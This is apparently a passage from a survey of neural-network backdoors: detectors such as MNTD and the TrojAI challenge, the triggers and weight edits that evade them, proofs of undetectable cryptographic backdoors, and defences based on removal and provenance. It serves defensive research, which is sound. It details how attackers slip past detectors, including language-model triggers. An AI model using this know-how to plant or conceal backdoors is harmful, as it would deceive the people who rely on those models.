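Each of the original papers matches only some of the conditions. Hong and colleagues used the same networks for edited and poisoned weights, but sometimes used different triggers. The EVAS experiments compared a searched architecture with ordinary ones, but not with one containing a designed backdoor. Li and colleagues used the same models for every attack, but different types of trigger.

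## What does a detector tuned to one kind miss in the other?

Every detector is fitted to some set of backdoors. Its designer may assume, for example, that the trigger is small and works on every image, or a program may learn from models that the researchers backdoored themselves. In both cases, good results on familiar backdoors are weak evidence about unfamiliar ones. Hong and colleagues make this complaint about earlier defences, which they think researchers designed for a limited adversary who only poisons data.

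### A detector that learns from examples

In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) built Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), a meta-classifier (a model that classifies other models) for detecting Trojans, or backdoors. They trained it on a wide range of attacks so that it would not depend on one kind.

The defender starts by training thousands of shadow models, which do the same task as the suspect model. The main experiments used 2,048 clean ones and 2,048 with backdoors. For each backdoor, a program randomly picks the trigger's shape, position, pattern and transparency, the target label and the share of the data to poison. The formula for a triggered image then includes a transparency α:

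x' = (1 − m)x + m·((1 − α)p + αx)

When α is 0.9, for example, the pixels under the mask are 10% pattern and 90% original image.

MNTD classifies a model by its outputs, without using its weights. The defender gives every shadow model the same ten inputs, called queries, and joins the outputs into one list, which has 100 numbers if there are ten classes. A small network then learns to tell from this list whether a model is clean. The queries start as random noise, and training adjusts them together with the small network so that clean and backdoored models respond as differently as possible. A query can be useful without containing the trigger. For example, clean models might spread their predictions for it over several labels, while backdoored models tend to favour one.

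Training the shadow models and the meta-classifier for MNIST took about 14 hours, but checking a suspect model then took about 3 milliseconds. The shadow models can be much less accurate than the models they help to check. The defender had only 2% of the CIFAR-10 training images, so the clean shadow models were 39% accurate, compared with 61% for the clean models under test.

MNTD averaged a ROC-AUC of 97% across nine tests on images, speech, electricity use and film reviews. Most of the triggers in these tests came from much the same range as those in the training examples, so Xu and colleagues ran further tests on attacks absent from the meta-classifier's training.

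### How MNTD handled unfamiliar attacks

The table gives ROC-AUC as a percentage, where 50% is no better than guessing.

| Difference from the training examples | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None (small patches) | 99.8% | 92.0% |
| Five larger trigger shapes | 96.7% to 99.9% | 89.4% to 97.6% |
| Each class has its own wrong label | 99.95% | 98.6% |
| Trojan Attack, which computes the trigger and retrains the model | 99.99% | 98.9% |
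| Latent attack, which takes effect after the user fine-tunes the model | 99.1% | 92.8% |
| Small patches, but shadow models trained on similar images from another source | 98.8% | 83.4% |

These results are good, especially for the two attacks that compute their triggers. A detector trained on random patterns could also recognise models with automatically generated patterns. Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small universal trigger, scored no better than 53% on Trojan Attack and on backdoors with a different wrong label for each class.

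However, every trigger in the table is a fixed pattern, and every backdoor came from training. Xu and colleagues describe Trojan Attack as changing the model's parameters directly, but its last step retrains the model on triggered images. The result is therefore not evidence about hand-edited weights.

In later tests by Ma and colleagues, input-aware triggers weakened MNTD much less than they weakened Neural Cleanse. Learning from varied examples may have helped MNTD, but the comparison is rough because MNTD tested whole models and Neural Cleanse tested individual classes.

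MNTD also did worse on unfamiliar architectures. Xu and colleagues took six standard architectures for telling dogs from cats, trained MNTD on five and tested it on the sixth, leaving out each one in turn. The scores ranged from 81% to 90%. Each score rests on only 16 clean and 16 backdoored models, so it could easily be off by 11 to 15 points, and the differences between architectures mean little. Even so, all six scores are lower than most of those in the table, perhaps partly because the images were harder and there were fewer shadow models.

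Training a detector only on clean models and having it flag anything unusual avoids fitting it to particular attacks. Xu and colleagues also tried this, but training on clean models alone did not teach the detector which differences mattered. It scored 94% and almost 100% on the electricity data, yet did no better than guessing on film reviews and on MNIST models with blended triggers.

MNTD also assumes that the attacker does not have the meta-classifier. Attackers who had it and trained their models to score low on it evaded detection every time, with little loss of accuracy. Xu and colleagues then made a version that picks the meta-classifier's weights at random and tunes new queries to match. This version scored between 76% and 97% against attackers who knew the method but not the random weights.

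### Changing the backdoors from round to round

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a much larger test of generalisation called TrojAI. Research teams built detectors for a series of challenge rounds and saw their results on a public leaderboard. IARPA says that after each round the testers analysed the conditions under which the detectors worked.

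The programme started in 2020, and its organisers published their final report in January 2026. The report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), lists 27 sets of models for tasks that include classifying images, answering questions, steering simulated agents and recognising malware. The sets contain 19,264 models, and about half have backdoors.

The teams could study the training models but never saw the test models, which stayed on servers at NIST. They could submit a detector roughly every 12 hours, and so tune it to the hidden models by trial and error. Many rounds had a third set of models to check for this. Because that set came from the same round, it could show whether a detector had adapted to particular models, but not whether it would recognise a new kind of backdoor.

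The organisers therefore also gave teams fewer models to learn from in some later rounds. The first round, in June 2020, had 1,000 models to learn from and 100 for testing. A language-model round in October 2024 had 11 to learn from and 136 for testing. Some rounds provided just one clean model and one with a backdoor, which left little to memorise and pushed teams towards more general methods.

Early triggers were coloured polygons. Later ones worked only on a certain class, in a certain place or in a certain colour, and some were filters that gave the whole image a sepia tone. Many trigger-inversion methods assume that the trigger is a compact patch, which is not true of these filters.

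The clearest figures on how a change of trigger affects detection come from a round on Android malware. To make the round difficult, the organisers first tested existing detectors on their own models. The best detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 on Combined Greedy, one of the methods for building triggers. If both figures used the same clean models, the detector must have averaged more than 0.87 on the other methods. All of these triggers were at least partly computed, since a program first worked out which features of an app most affected the classifier. A detector's performance can therefore vary a great deal even among automatically generated triggers.

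The way the organisers made the models also affected which detectors did well. When they fine-tuned many models from one public model, weight analysis was easier because detectors could subtract the original weights and examine the difference. Trigger inversion worked better on models trained from scratch. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach overall, particularly on larger models. But the triggers they describe are fixed patterns, filters, phrases or feature values, so this ranking may not hold for triggers computed separately for each input.

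Methods that worked in one field often failed in another, and adapting them took substantial work. In large language models, BAIT and the scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues both found most of the fixed-answer backdoors they were tested on. Reese and colleagues therefore overgeneralise when they call traditional detection obsolete and computationally infeasible for these models.

### Did TrojAI cover architectural backdoors?

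Childress and colleagues write that Round 15 of TrojAI, in 2024, switched from patches in the input to backdoors in the model's graph. The organisers, Reese and colleagues, contradict this. They say they left out architectural backdoors because a buyer can find them more easily, by comparing the delivered network with a well-known published design. They list ten sets of models from 2024 and describe none as having such backdoors.

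TrojAI's results therefore do not show how well a detector finds a backdoor in the architecture. They may also show little about how well it finds hand-edited weights. The final report explains how BadEdit and similar methods work but does not connect them to any round. The rounds it describes in detail used poisoned data or, for the simulated agents, rewards that encouraged bad behaviour when the trigger was present.

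### Poisoned data and edited weights

When an attacker edits a model's weights after training, the edit leaves no poisoned examples in the training data for a filter to find. A careful check of that data could therefore give a user false confidence in a model that someone has since altered.

MNTD's performance on hand-edited weights is harder to predict, and there appears to be no published test of it. MNTD might do worse on them than on poisoned models if its queries pick up unintended triggers, which Hong and colleagues found less often in some of their edited networks. This is an inference from a different experiment, and editing could also leave other traces that MNTD would detect.

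A detector that looks for edited weights can also miss a backdoor made by poisoning the training data. A user with a trusted copy of a model can find edited weights in another copy by comparing the two, whatever the trigger is. The comparison is useless if the attacker poisoned the data before the model was first trained, because the trusted copy contains the backdoor too. It is also less useful after fine-tuning, which normally changes many weights for harmless reasons.

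### Fixed and generated triggers

The mismatch between tests for universal triggers and triggers generated for each input (input-aware triggers) is the best documented, because Ma and colleagues measured it directly. Beatrix, their detector for input-aware triggers, did about as well on universal ones, so a detector built for the harder case may also cover the easier one.

A person can also design a trigger that defeats a test for universal triggers. In TrojAI, many of the polygon triggers worked on images of only one class. To train a model to ignore the polygon on other classes, the organisers also put it on images of those classes and kept their correct labels. Nguyen and Tran used a similar method to teach a classifier to ignore triggers made for a different image.

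A defender could respond by searching for a trigger for each pair of classes, but this takes far longer. A model with ten classes needs ten searches for a universal trigger and 90 for a trigger that makes the model mistake one particular class for another. With 100 classes, the numbers are 100 and 9,900. Detection depends on how many inputs one pattern works on, which a defender can't infer from whether a person or a program made the pattern.

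### Odd words and natural phrases

Text filters that flag out-of-place words can find a rare trigger word. They should miss the trigger "fast food" in a question about fast food, but this is an inference, because Li and colleagues tested their agent's triggers with GPT-4 rather than such a filter.

Testing the model on ordinary topics has the opposite weakness. It could expose the fast-food backdoor but would miss one triggered by a made-up word that no tester would think to type. The organisers of TrojAI faced the same trade-off when choosing between random words and common phrases as triggers.

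The model's answer can also reveal a backdoor. In TrojAI's first language-model round, both the triggers and the answers were fixed texts. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and models that had learned this phrase would complete it after seeing only "mercury". This made detection very easy, so the organisers changed the answers. The new models responded to a fixed trigger by answering the question correctly and then advertising a fictional product, writing a new advertisement to suit the question.

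BAIT would probably miss such a backdoor, because it looks for one target text whose words predict each other. The scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues might still recover the trigger, since the model may have memorised it, but the scanner's final check would need a measure for advertising. Neither prediction has been tested in published work.

The same problem occurs outside language. TrojAI's simulated agents had to cross a grid without stepping on squares of lava. In one round, the trigger changed the agent's inputs to values that never occur in the normal game. In the next round, the trigger was a cross of five lava squares, which can appear by chance when the game places lava at random. A filter for impossible inputs should catch the first trigger and miss the second, even though people designed both.

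### Added branches and ordinary operators

Comparing a network with its specification can reveal an added branch, but not a weakness like the one Pang and colleagues found with EVAS, whose designs contain only ordinary operators.

The TrojAI organisers' reason for leaving architectures out does not cover every case. A buyer can compare a standard network with the published version, but an architecture produced by a new search has no earlier version to check against. A compiler can also add operations after the buyer has checked the design.

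Training a trigger generator against the network could expose an EVAS-like weakness, but would probably miss a hand-designed branch that responds only to one exact pattern. The generator learns from small changes in the network's output, and such a branch outputs 0 until the whole pattern is present, so nothing would guide the generator towards that pattern.

MNTD should miss these branches because, in the designs by Langford and colleagues, the branch has no effect unless the trigger is present. If none of MNTD's ten queries contains the trigger, the network's outputs are identical to those of a clean network with the same weights, so no amount of training would let a meta-classifier tell them apart. This is a deduction from the design, not a measured result.

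### Testing a detector on both kinds

Since so many of these combinations are untested, how researchers report a test matters. The numbers in the rest of this section are invented, except those for TrojAI.

Suppose a test set has 100 backdoored models, 90 made by data poisoning and 10 by hand-editing weights. A detector that catches 95% of the poisoned models and 10% of the edited ones will catch 85.5 + 1 = 86.5 of the 100 on average. Its pooled detection rate is therefore 86.5%, even though it misses 90% of the edited models. With 50 models of each kind, the same detector would score 52.5%, and with 10 poisoned and 90 edited it would score 18.5%. Because the pooled rate depends on the mix the tester chose, researchers should report a separate rate for each kind.

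Results from small groups of models also need a margin of error. If the detector catches one of 10 edited models, its true detection rate could be from almost 0 to about 45%. Even the top of that range is far below 95%, so 10 models are enough to show a failure this large, though not enough to show that a detector works.

A perfect score on a small group of models can also be misleading. If a detector misses a share p of edited models, the chance that it catches 20 in a row is (1 − p)²⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.14. At the usual 95% confidence level, a detector with no misses in 20 models could therefore miss up to about 14% of edited models in general. Ruling out a miss rate above 5% takes 59 models without a miss, and ruling out one above 1% takes 299.

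This calculation assumes the models are independent. Twenty copies of one network with slightly different edits would be closer to a single test repeated 20 times. The TrojAI organisers trained models from scratch where they could, partly because models fine-tuned from the same source tend to have similar weights.

TrojAI adopted ROC-AUC as its main measure because the earlier one, cross-entropy, heavily penalised detectors that were confident and wrong, and teams had spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities. But ROC-AUC only measures whether backdoored models score higher than clean ones, so a detector with a perfect ROC-AUC can still miss backdoors, depending on the threshold the user chooses. Suppose clean models score between 0.1 and 0.3, edited models between 0.35 and 0.45, and poisoned models between 0.7 and 0.9. The ROC-AUC is perfect for both kinds of backdoor, but a user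 who set the threshold at 0.5 after seeing only clean and poisoned models would miss every edited one.

Researchers can measure how well a detector generalises by using only one kind of backdoor to train it and set its threshold, then testing it on the other kind. They can then swap the two kinds and repeat the test. The table shows possible results.

| Backdoors used to fit the detector | Poisoned models caught | Edited models caught | False alarms, ordinary clean models | False alarms, harmlessly edited models |
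|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 95% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Edited | 15% | 90% | 5% | 85% |
| Both | 94% | 88% | 5% | 80% |

The detector in the bottom row would look successful without the last column, which shows that it flags almost any edited model, including one in which a developer has corrected a wrong fact. Each backdoored model needs a clean partner with the same architecture, training data and history of changes. A poisoned model's partner is trained in the same way without the poisoned examples. The partner of a model with edited weights has harmless edits of a similar size. The partner of a searched architecture comes from an ordinary search of the same set of designs.

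False alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI because detectors often flagged ordinary mistakes instead of backdoors. The organisers responded by making their models as accurate as they could and reasonably resistant to adversarial examples, which made it clearer what the detectors were finding. Models that people download may be less carefully made, so a detector could raise more false alarms on them than in the competition.

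When backdoors are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose 10 of 1,000 downloaded models have a backdoor, and a detector catches 95% of backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. On average it will raise 9.5 correct alarms and 49.5 false ones, so about one alarm in six will be correct. If all 10 backdoors were hand-edited and the detector caught 10% of those, about one alarm in 50 would be correct.

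## Can any detector cover every kind of backdoor?

Hong and colleagues, who edited weights by hand, doubt that anyone can build a detector for every kind of backdoor. They compare the user of an outsourced network to a customer who sends a specification to a software company and gets back a compiled program. Security tools can recognise known malicious code and remove code that never runs, but no automatic tool can find every new backdoor a programmer might hide.

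They argue that networks are like programs because an attacker has so much freedom. An attacker making an adversarial example usually has to stay within limits, such as changing 1,024 pixels by at most 3% each. Researchers have proved that some defences withstand any change within such limits. An attacker editing a network, however, can set millions or billions of weights to any value.

Theory supports part of the comparison. Checking whether a network has a given property is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. For recurrent networks, which feed their results back into themselves and can run indefinitely, no method, however slow, works in every case. But these results concern the hardest cases. An ordinary classifier has a finite number of possible inputs, so a defender could in principle test them all. In practice there are too many, since even MNIST images have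 256⁷⁸⁴, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, possibilities. Hong and colleagues note that researchers have verified networks with a million parameters, though often ones designed to be easy to analyse.

### No perfect detector, but perhaps a useful one

The software analogy suggests that every detector misses some backdoor, and an attacker who knows the detector can build one that evades it. Detectors may still be useful. Hong and colleagues grant that for any single backdoored network, some detector finds the backdoor. A defender who knows the backdoor can build such a detector.

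The concession is weaker than it sounds, because a program that only recognises one network's file by its checksum counts as a detector for that network. A useful detector has to find most of the backdoors that attackers actually use, with few false alarms. Virus scanners work this way and, though imperfect, stop a lot of known malware. The analogy doesn't rule out a similar tool for neural networks, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

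Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, proved a more exact version for poisoned data. They considered a universal detector, which must work for any clean data and any backdoor, and made its task easier by giving it the whole training set and exact knowledge of what clean data looks like. If there are infinitely many possible examples, every such detector does no better than random guessing on some combination of data and backdoor. If the number is finite, the detector can do better only with an enormous training set, which by their formula means more than 10⁹⁰⁰ examples for images the size of MNIST's.

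Pichler and colleagues conclude that a detector has to assume something about the attacker. They say their result does not rule out detection in specific scenarios, and they point to detectors that already work in some of them.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, reached a similar conclusion about the training data. Suppose a retailer's logo appears in many photographs of shoes and in no others, so a network learns to label anything with the logo as a shoe. The logo might be there because the retailer sells only shoes, or because an attacker added it. If the images would be identical in both cases, nobody can tell from the images which is true. Khaddaj and colleagues then assumed that a backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data, and built a detector whose theoretical guarantees depend on that assumption, so they do not cover a backdoor that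 is weaker than some natural feature.

### Backdoors that provably escape inspection

These results show that each detector misses some backdoors, but different detectors could miss different ones. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, constructed backdoors that escape a whole class of detectors at once. In their example, a bank outsources the training of a loan classifier. The trainer keeps a secret key and uses it to find small changes to applicants' details, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantee approval. The trainer then sells these changes to the applicants.

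A backdoor is called undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. An inspector with unlimited time could search for the backdoor's key.

Their first theorem concerns an inspector who can choose inputs and see the outputs but can't look inside the model. The construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The trainer adds a signature check to the classifier, so that any input containing a valid signature gets the attacker's answer. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original.

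That remains true if the inspector can read the weights, but such an inspector might notice the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide. Comparing the network with a trusted specification should also reveal the check, as it should any other component that a designer adds by hand.

Fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor. The same paper proves that anyone can convert a network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but whose weights never change under gradient descent, the usual training method. A user who fine-tuned the converted network would find that no weight had changed, which could be a clue to the conversion.

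In the second theorem, the inspector can see the architecture, the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. But the theorem covers far fewer models. These have one hidden layer with fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, which look random to any efficient test but contain a hidden pattern that serves as the key. In one version, adding the pattern to an input reverses the values in the hidden layer, which reverses the classification.

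The pattern is a universal trigger, so anyone who sees the same input with and without the pattern can copy it. Trigger inversion still can't reveal the tampering, because the proof rules out detection by any efficient method.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in that version, someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work at least as well as the attacker's. The attacker can therefore hide the tampering but gains no power that others lack.

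Their own construction does give the attacker such a power, and it works in deep networks. The first layer must compress the input using random weights that stay fixed during training. The later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range.

Even an inspector with unlimited computing power would do little better than chance at detecting this backdoor. Suppose the first layer turns 10,000 input values into 100. Leaving aside constants and logarithms in the bound, an inspector shown a clean or a backdoored model with equal probability would guess correctly at most about 55% of the time.

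The key lets the attacker change an input greatly while the output stays almost the same, whereas most backdoors force a chosen label. In a small experiment with pictures of clothing, the network's outputs for an ankle boot and its altered version were much closer together than its outputs for two ordinary ankle boots. An attacker could use this to create a false match in a system that compares outputs.

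*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and Karbasi, 2024) extended the idea to networks that a company has obfuscated (rewritten to conceal how they work). Bogdanov and colleagues consider such constructions far from practical, partly because the clean models must also contain obfuscated circuits. Draguns and colleagues (2024) built related cryptographic backdoors into transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

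Most of these results depend on unproven but widely accepted assumptions. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Lattice problems involve finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid, and encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on these problems being hard. The planted clique problem is to find a tightly connected group hidden in a large random graph.

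| Construction | What the inspector may see | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check, 2022 | Inputs and outputs | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Random cosine features, 2022 | Everything | One hidden layer with fixed random weights | Lattice problems are hard |
| Random ReLU features, 2022 | Everything | One hidden layer with fixed random weights | The planted clique problem is hard |
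| Kalavasis and colleagues, 2024 | Weights and architecture | Obfuscated networks | Secure obfuscation is possible |
| Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026 | Everything | Deep networks that meet the three conditions | None for hiding the backdoor; hard lattice problems for keeping its power exclusive |

None of the proofs that allow full inspection covers an ordinary image classifier in which training adjusts every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether the backdoors hidden in random numbers would survive further training.

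### When a defender can win

The undetectable backdoors of 2022 defeat an inspector who has to judge a model in advance. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked whether a defender does better by waiting for a suspicious input. They defined the problem as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f from an agreed class.
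2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function from the same class. It has to give a different answer from f on the trigger, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input, or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender sees the function's full description. The class is defendable if the defender has a strategy that wins with high probability against every attacker. The trigger must be random, because an attacker who chose it could too easily make the two cases look the same.

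With unlimited computing power, defence works reliably only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the class's VC dimension. The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers.

The defender estimates what the answer to a suspicious input should have been. It takes a sample of the suspect function's answers, small enough to probably contain none of the altered ones, and fits a new function to them. It repeats this with many samples. If most of the new functions give a different answer from the suspect function on the suspicious input, the defender reports a backdoor.

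Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000. If the backdoor changes one answer in a million, the proof limits the defender's error rate to about 1.5%. If it changes one in a thousand, the proof guarantees nothing better than random guessing. Large neural networks can fit huge numbers of arbitrary labels, so their VC dimension is very high, and the guarantee would cover only backdoors that change an answer extremely rarely.

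The general strategy is also too slow to use. Christiano and colleagues proved that defence within realistic limits on computing time is possible for every class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. If one-way functions and secure obfuscation exist, no such defence can cover all circuits of reasonable size, because an attacker can scramble the function so that even someone with its full description and the trigger can't tell that the answer has changed.

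Defending against a backdoor can take much less computation than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions and ends at a leaf that holds the answer. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a leaf at least 30 questions deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs needs an unusually deep leaf in either the original tree or the altered one. The defender therefore only has to count the questions the input passed through, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

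This check uses how the function computes its answer, and Christiano and colleagues hope similar methods will work for other models. They also describe a logical formula whose steps each look normal on the trigger, so looking for rare activity at each step would miss the backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user who only wants correct answers may not need to know whether a model has a backdoor. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed a defence that doesn't depend on detection. The user makes several copies of each input, adds different random noise to each copy, and averages the model's answers. This cancels any trigger that changes the input by much less than the noise does. An attacker who knows how much noise the user will add can prepare a larger trigger, and adding more noise in response makes the model less accurate.

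*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) identifies another weakness of averaging a model's answers over nearby inputs. An attacker who wants to control the answer for one input can also corrupt the answers for all the inputs close to it, so the average is still the attacker's answer. This hardly affects the model's overall accuracy.

Their alternative is to remove a backdoor's effects without finding it, much as washing your hands removes germs you can't see. They illustrate it with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers to a randomly scattered 15% of questions. Suppose a user wants 37 + 45, working with remainders after division by 100, and picks the random number 80. The program calculates 37 + 80 = 17 and 45 − 80 = 65, then 17 + 65 = 82. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this with new random numbers and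 takes the most common answer, the chance of an error becomes very small, even though the user doesn't know which questions the program gets wrong.

A similar method works for a model if the correct answers follow a simple enough rule. When the rule is linear, the answer for an input x is the sum of the answers for any two inputs that add up to x. The defender can therefore split x into two random inputs that each look ordinary, run the model on both and add the answers. The attacker can't corrupt the answers to many ordinary inputs without lowering the model's accuracy, which the defender can measure.

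The 2024 paper proves versions of this for data whose labels nearly follow a linear or polynomial rule, and for another family of rules that includes shallow decision trees. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the attacker built the model, so it covers both handcrafted and automatically generated backdoors. But it requires the right kind of data, and the paper shows that no such method can work for every kind. Nobody has shown that the labels of photographs or the answers of a chatbot follow rules this simple. The method is also useful only if it takes fewer resources than training a new model.

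In the 2024 game by Christiano and colleagues, the attacker chooses the data and the input is random. In the 2024 paper on removal, the attacker picks the input but doesn't control the data. BadNets fits the second arrangement better because its attacker chose the trigger.

### What the proofs say about the two kinds

The undetectable constructions are handcrafted in the sense that a person wrote the procedure, although random sampling and training supply many of the weights. They show what a skilled designer could do in certain models, but not that every handcrafted backdoor is hard to detect. No theorem covers the weight edits by Hong and colleagues, so the evidence that those edits are stealthy comes from the tests the researchers ran.

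Childress and colleagues describe the 2022 result as being about edited weights that are indistinguishable from clean ones. But in the constructions that withstand full inspection, the attacker tampers with random numbers before training and edits nothing afterwards, so this description could wrongly suggest a link with Hong's method.

The proofs are even less informative about automatically generated backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues expect data poisoning to fail their definition of undetectability, because methods such as spectral signatures can often find the poisoned examples. A search for weak architectures or a trained trigger generator optimises attack success or a proxy for it, and nothing in that objective favours a cryptographic construction. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated circuits, though it might produce networks that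 are hard to understand in a less formal sense.

Automation could still spread undetectable backdoors. A program or a language-model agent could follow a cryptographer's procedure, and the proof of undetectability would apply to the resulting model just as it would to one made by hand.

Christiano and colleagues add that knowing how a function was built can make detection much easier. In their impossibility proof, a defender with the secret key behind the original function could easily find the trigger. This is a reason to keep records of how a model was made as well as inspecting the finished file.

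### Controlling where a model comes from

Several measures protect against backdoors without the need to detect them. The table's assessments of practicality are judgements based on what each measure requires.

| Measure | What it can rule out | What it leaves open | Practicality in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of training data and code | Outsiders adding examples or changing the program | Poison already in the data; tampered random numbers, starting models or compilers | Realistic for small in-house models, hard for models trained on web text |
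| Reproducible builds | A file that doesn't match its published source | Anything malicious in the source, data or tools | Realistic for compiling a model, difficult for large training runs |
| Signed models | Changes to the file after signing | Anything the signer did or overlooked | Easy and cheap |
| Proof of training | Weights that the declared data and procedure did not produce | Poisoned data and malicious designs | Mostly limited to small models |
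| Retraining a trusted architecture | Backdoors in the supplied weights | Poisoned data, a misplaced trust in the design, later tampering | Realistic for many classifiers, too expensive for most users of large language models |

A build is reproducible if someone else can repeat it and get exactly the same file. Hong and colleagues explain that this is hard for training because specialised chips gain speed by doing calculations in an order that can vary between runs. This changes how the results are rounded, and the small differences build up. Langford and colleagues did obtain identical weights from paired training runs, so exact repetition is possible in a controlled experiment, but repeating a large run would cost about as much as the original.

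Proofs of training would spare the user that burden. A zero-knowledge proof lets a supplier prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The supplier first commits to the data and the model, which fixes them without publishing them. *ZKBoost* (2026) does this for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. To produce a valid proof, the supplier must have a data set and a model that the declared algorithm produced from it.

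Such a proof would stop an attacker from editing the weights after training, because the edited weights would no longer match, but it would not stop one who poisoned the data and then trained honestly. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) explicitly excludes suppliers who freely choose or forge the committed data. The user can reduce this risk by supplying the data, but would still have to trust whoever collected it.

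The random numbers also need checking, because the second construction from 2022 requires only tampering with them. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the user could supply the numbers, the trainer could prove that they were drawn correctly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, could generate them together. They consider the problem much harder when the supplier also provides the expertise, because the user then has no agreed procedure to check against.

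The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, says training is substantially harder to prove than inference (the use of a finished model) because training is long, often random and orders of magnitude more complex. It also describes ZkAudit, which lets auditors request further calculations on data and weights that the supplier has committed to. An auditor might use this to run a poisoning filter on secret data, but the filter would still miss the kinds of poisoning it misses on data that isn't secret.

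*zkLLMPoT* (2026) offers a guarantee about the result of a language model's training. The supplier can't swap the weights, change the declared architecture or claim a better score on a public set of texts than the model achieves. This is useful against a supplier who exaggerates, but a backdoored model that does well on ordinary text could still pass with an accurate score.

Proofs of inference have a similar limit. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a system that attaches to each answer a proof that it came from the model the provider committed to. This should expose a provider who secretly switches models, and probably a compiler that adds a hidden branch, because the altered answer would not match the committed model's calculation. But if the committed model already has a backdoor, the proof will still be valid, because the attacker's answer did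 come from that model.

Retraining avoids the need for a proof if the user has the data and computing power. The user should also generate new random numbers, since reusing the supplier's could bring back a backdoor hidden in them. The architecture has to come from a trusted source, because branches designed into it survive retraining, and architectures found by search keep part of their weakness.
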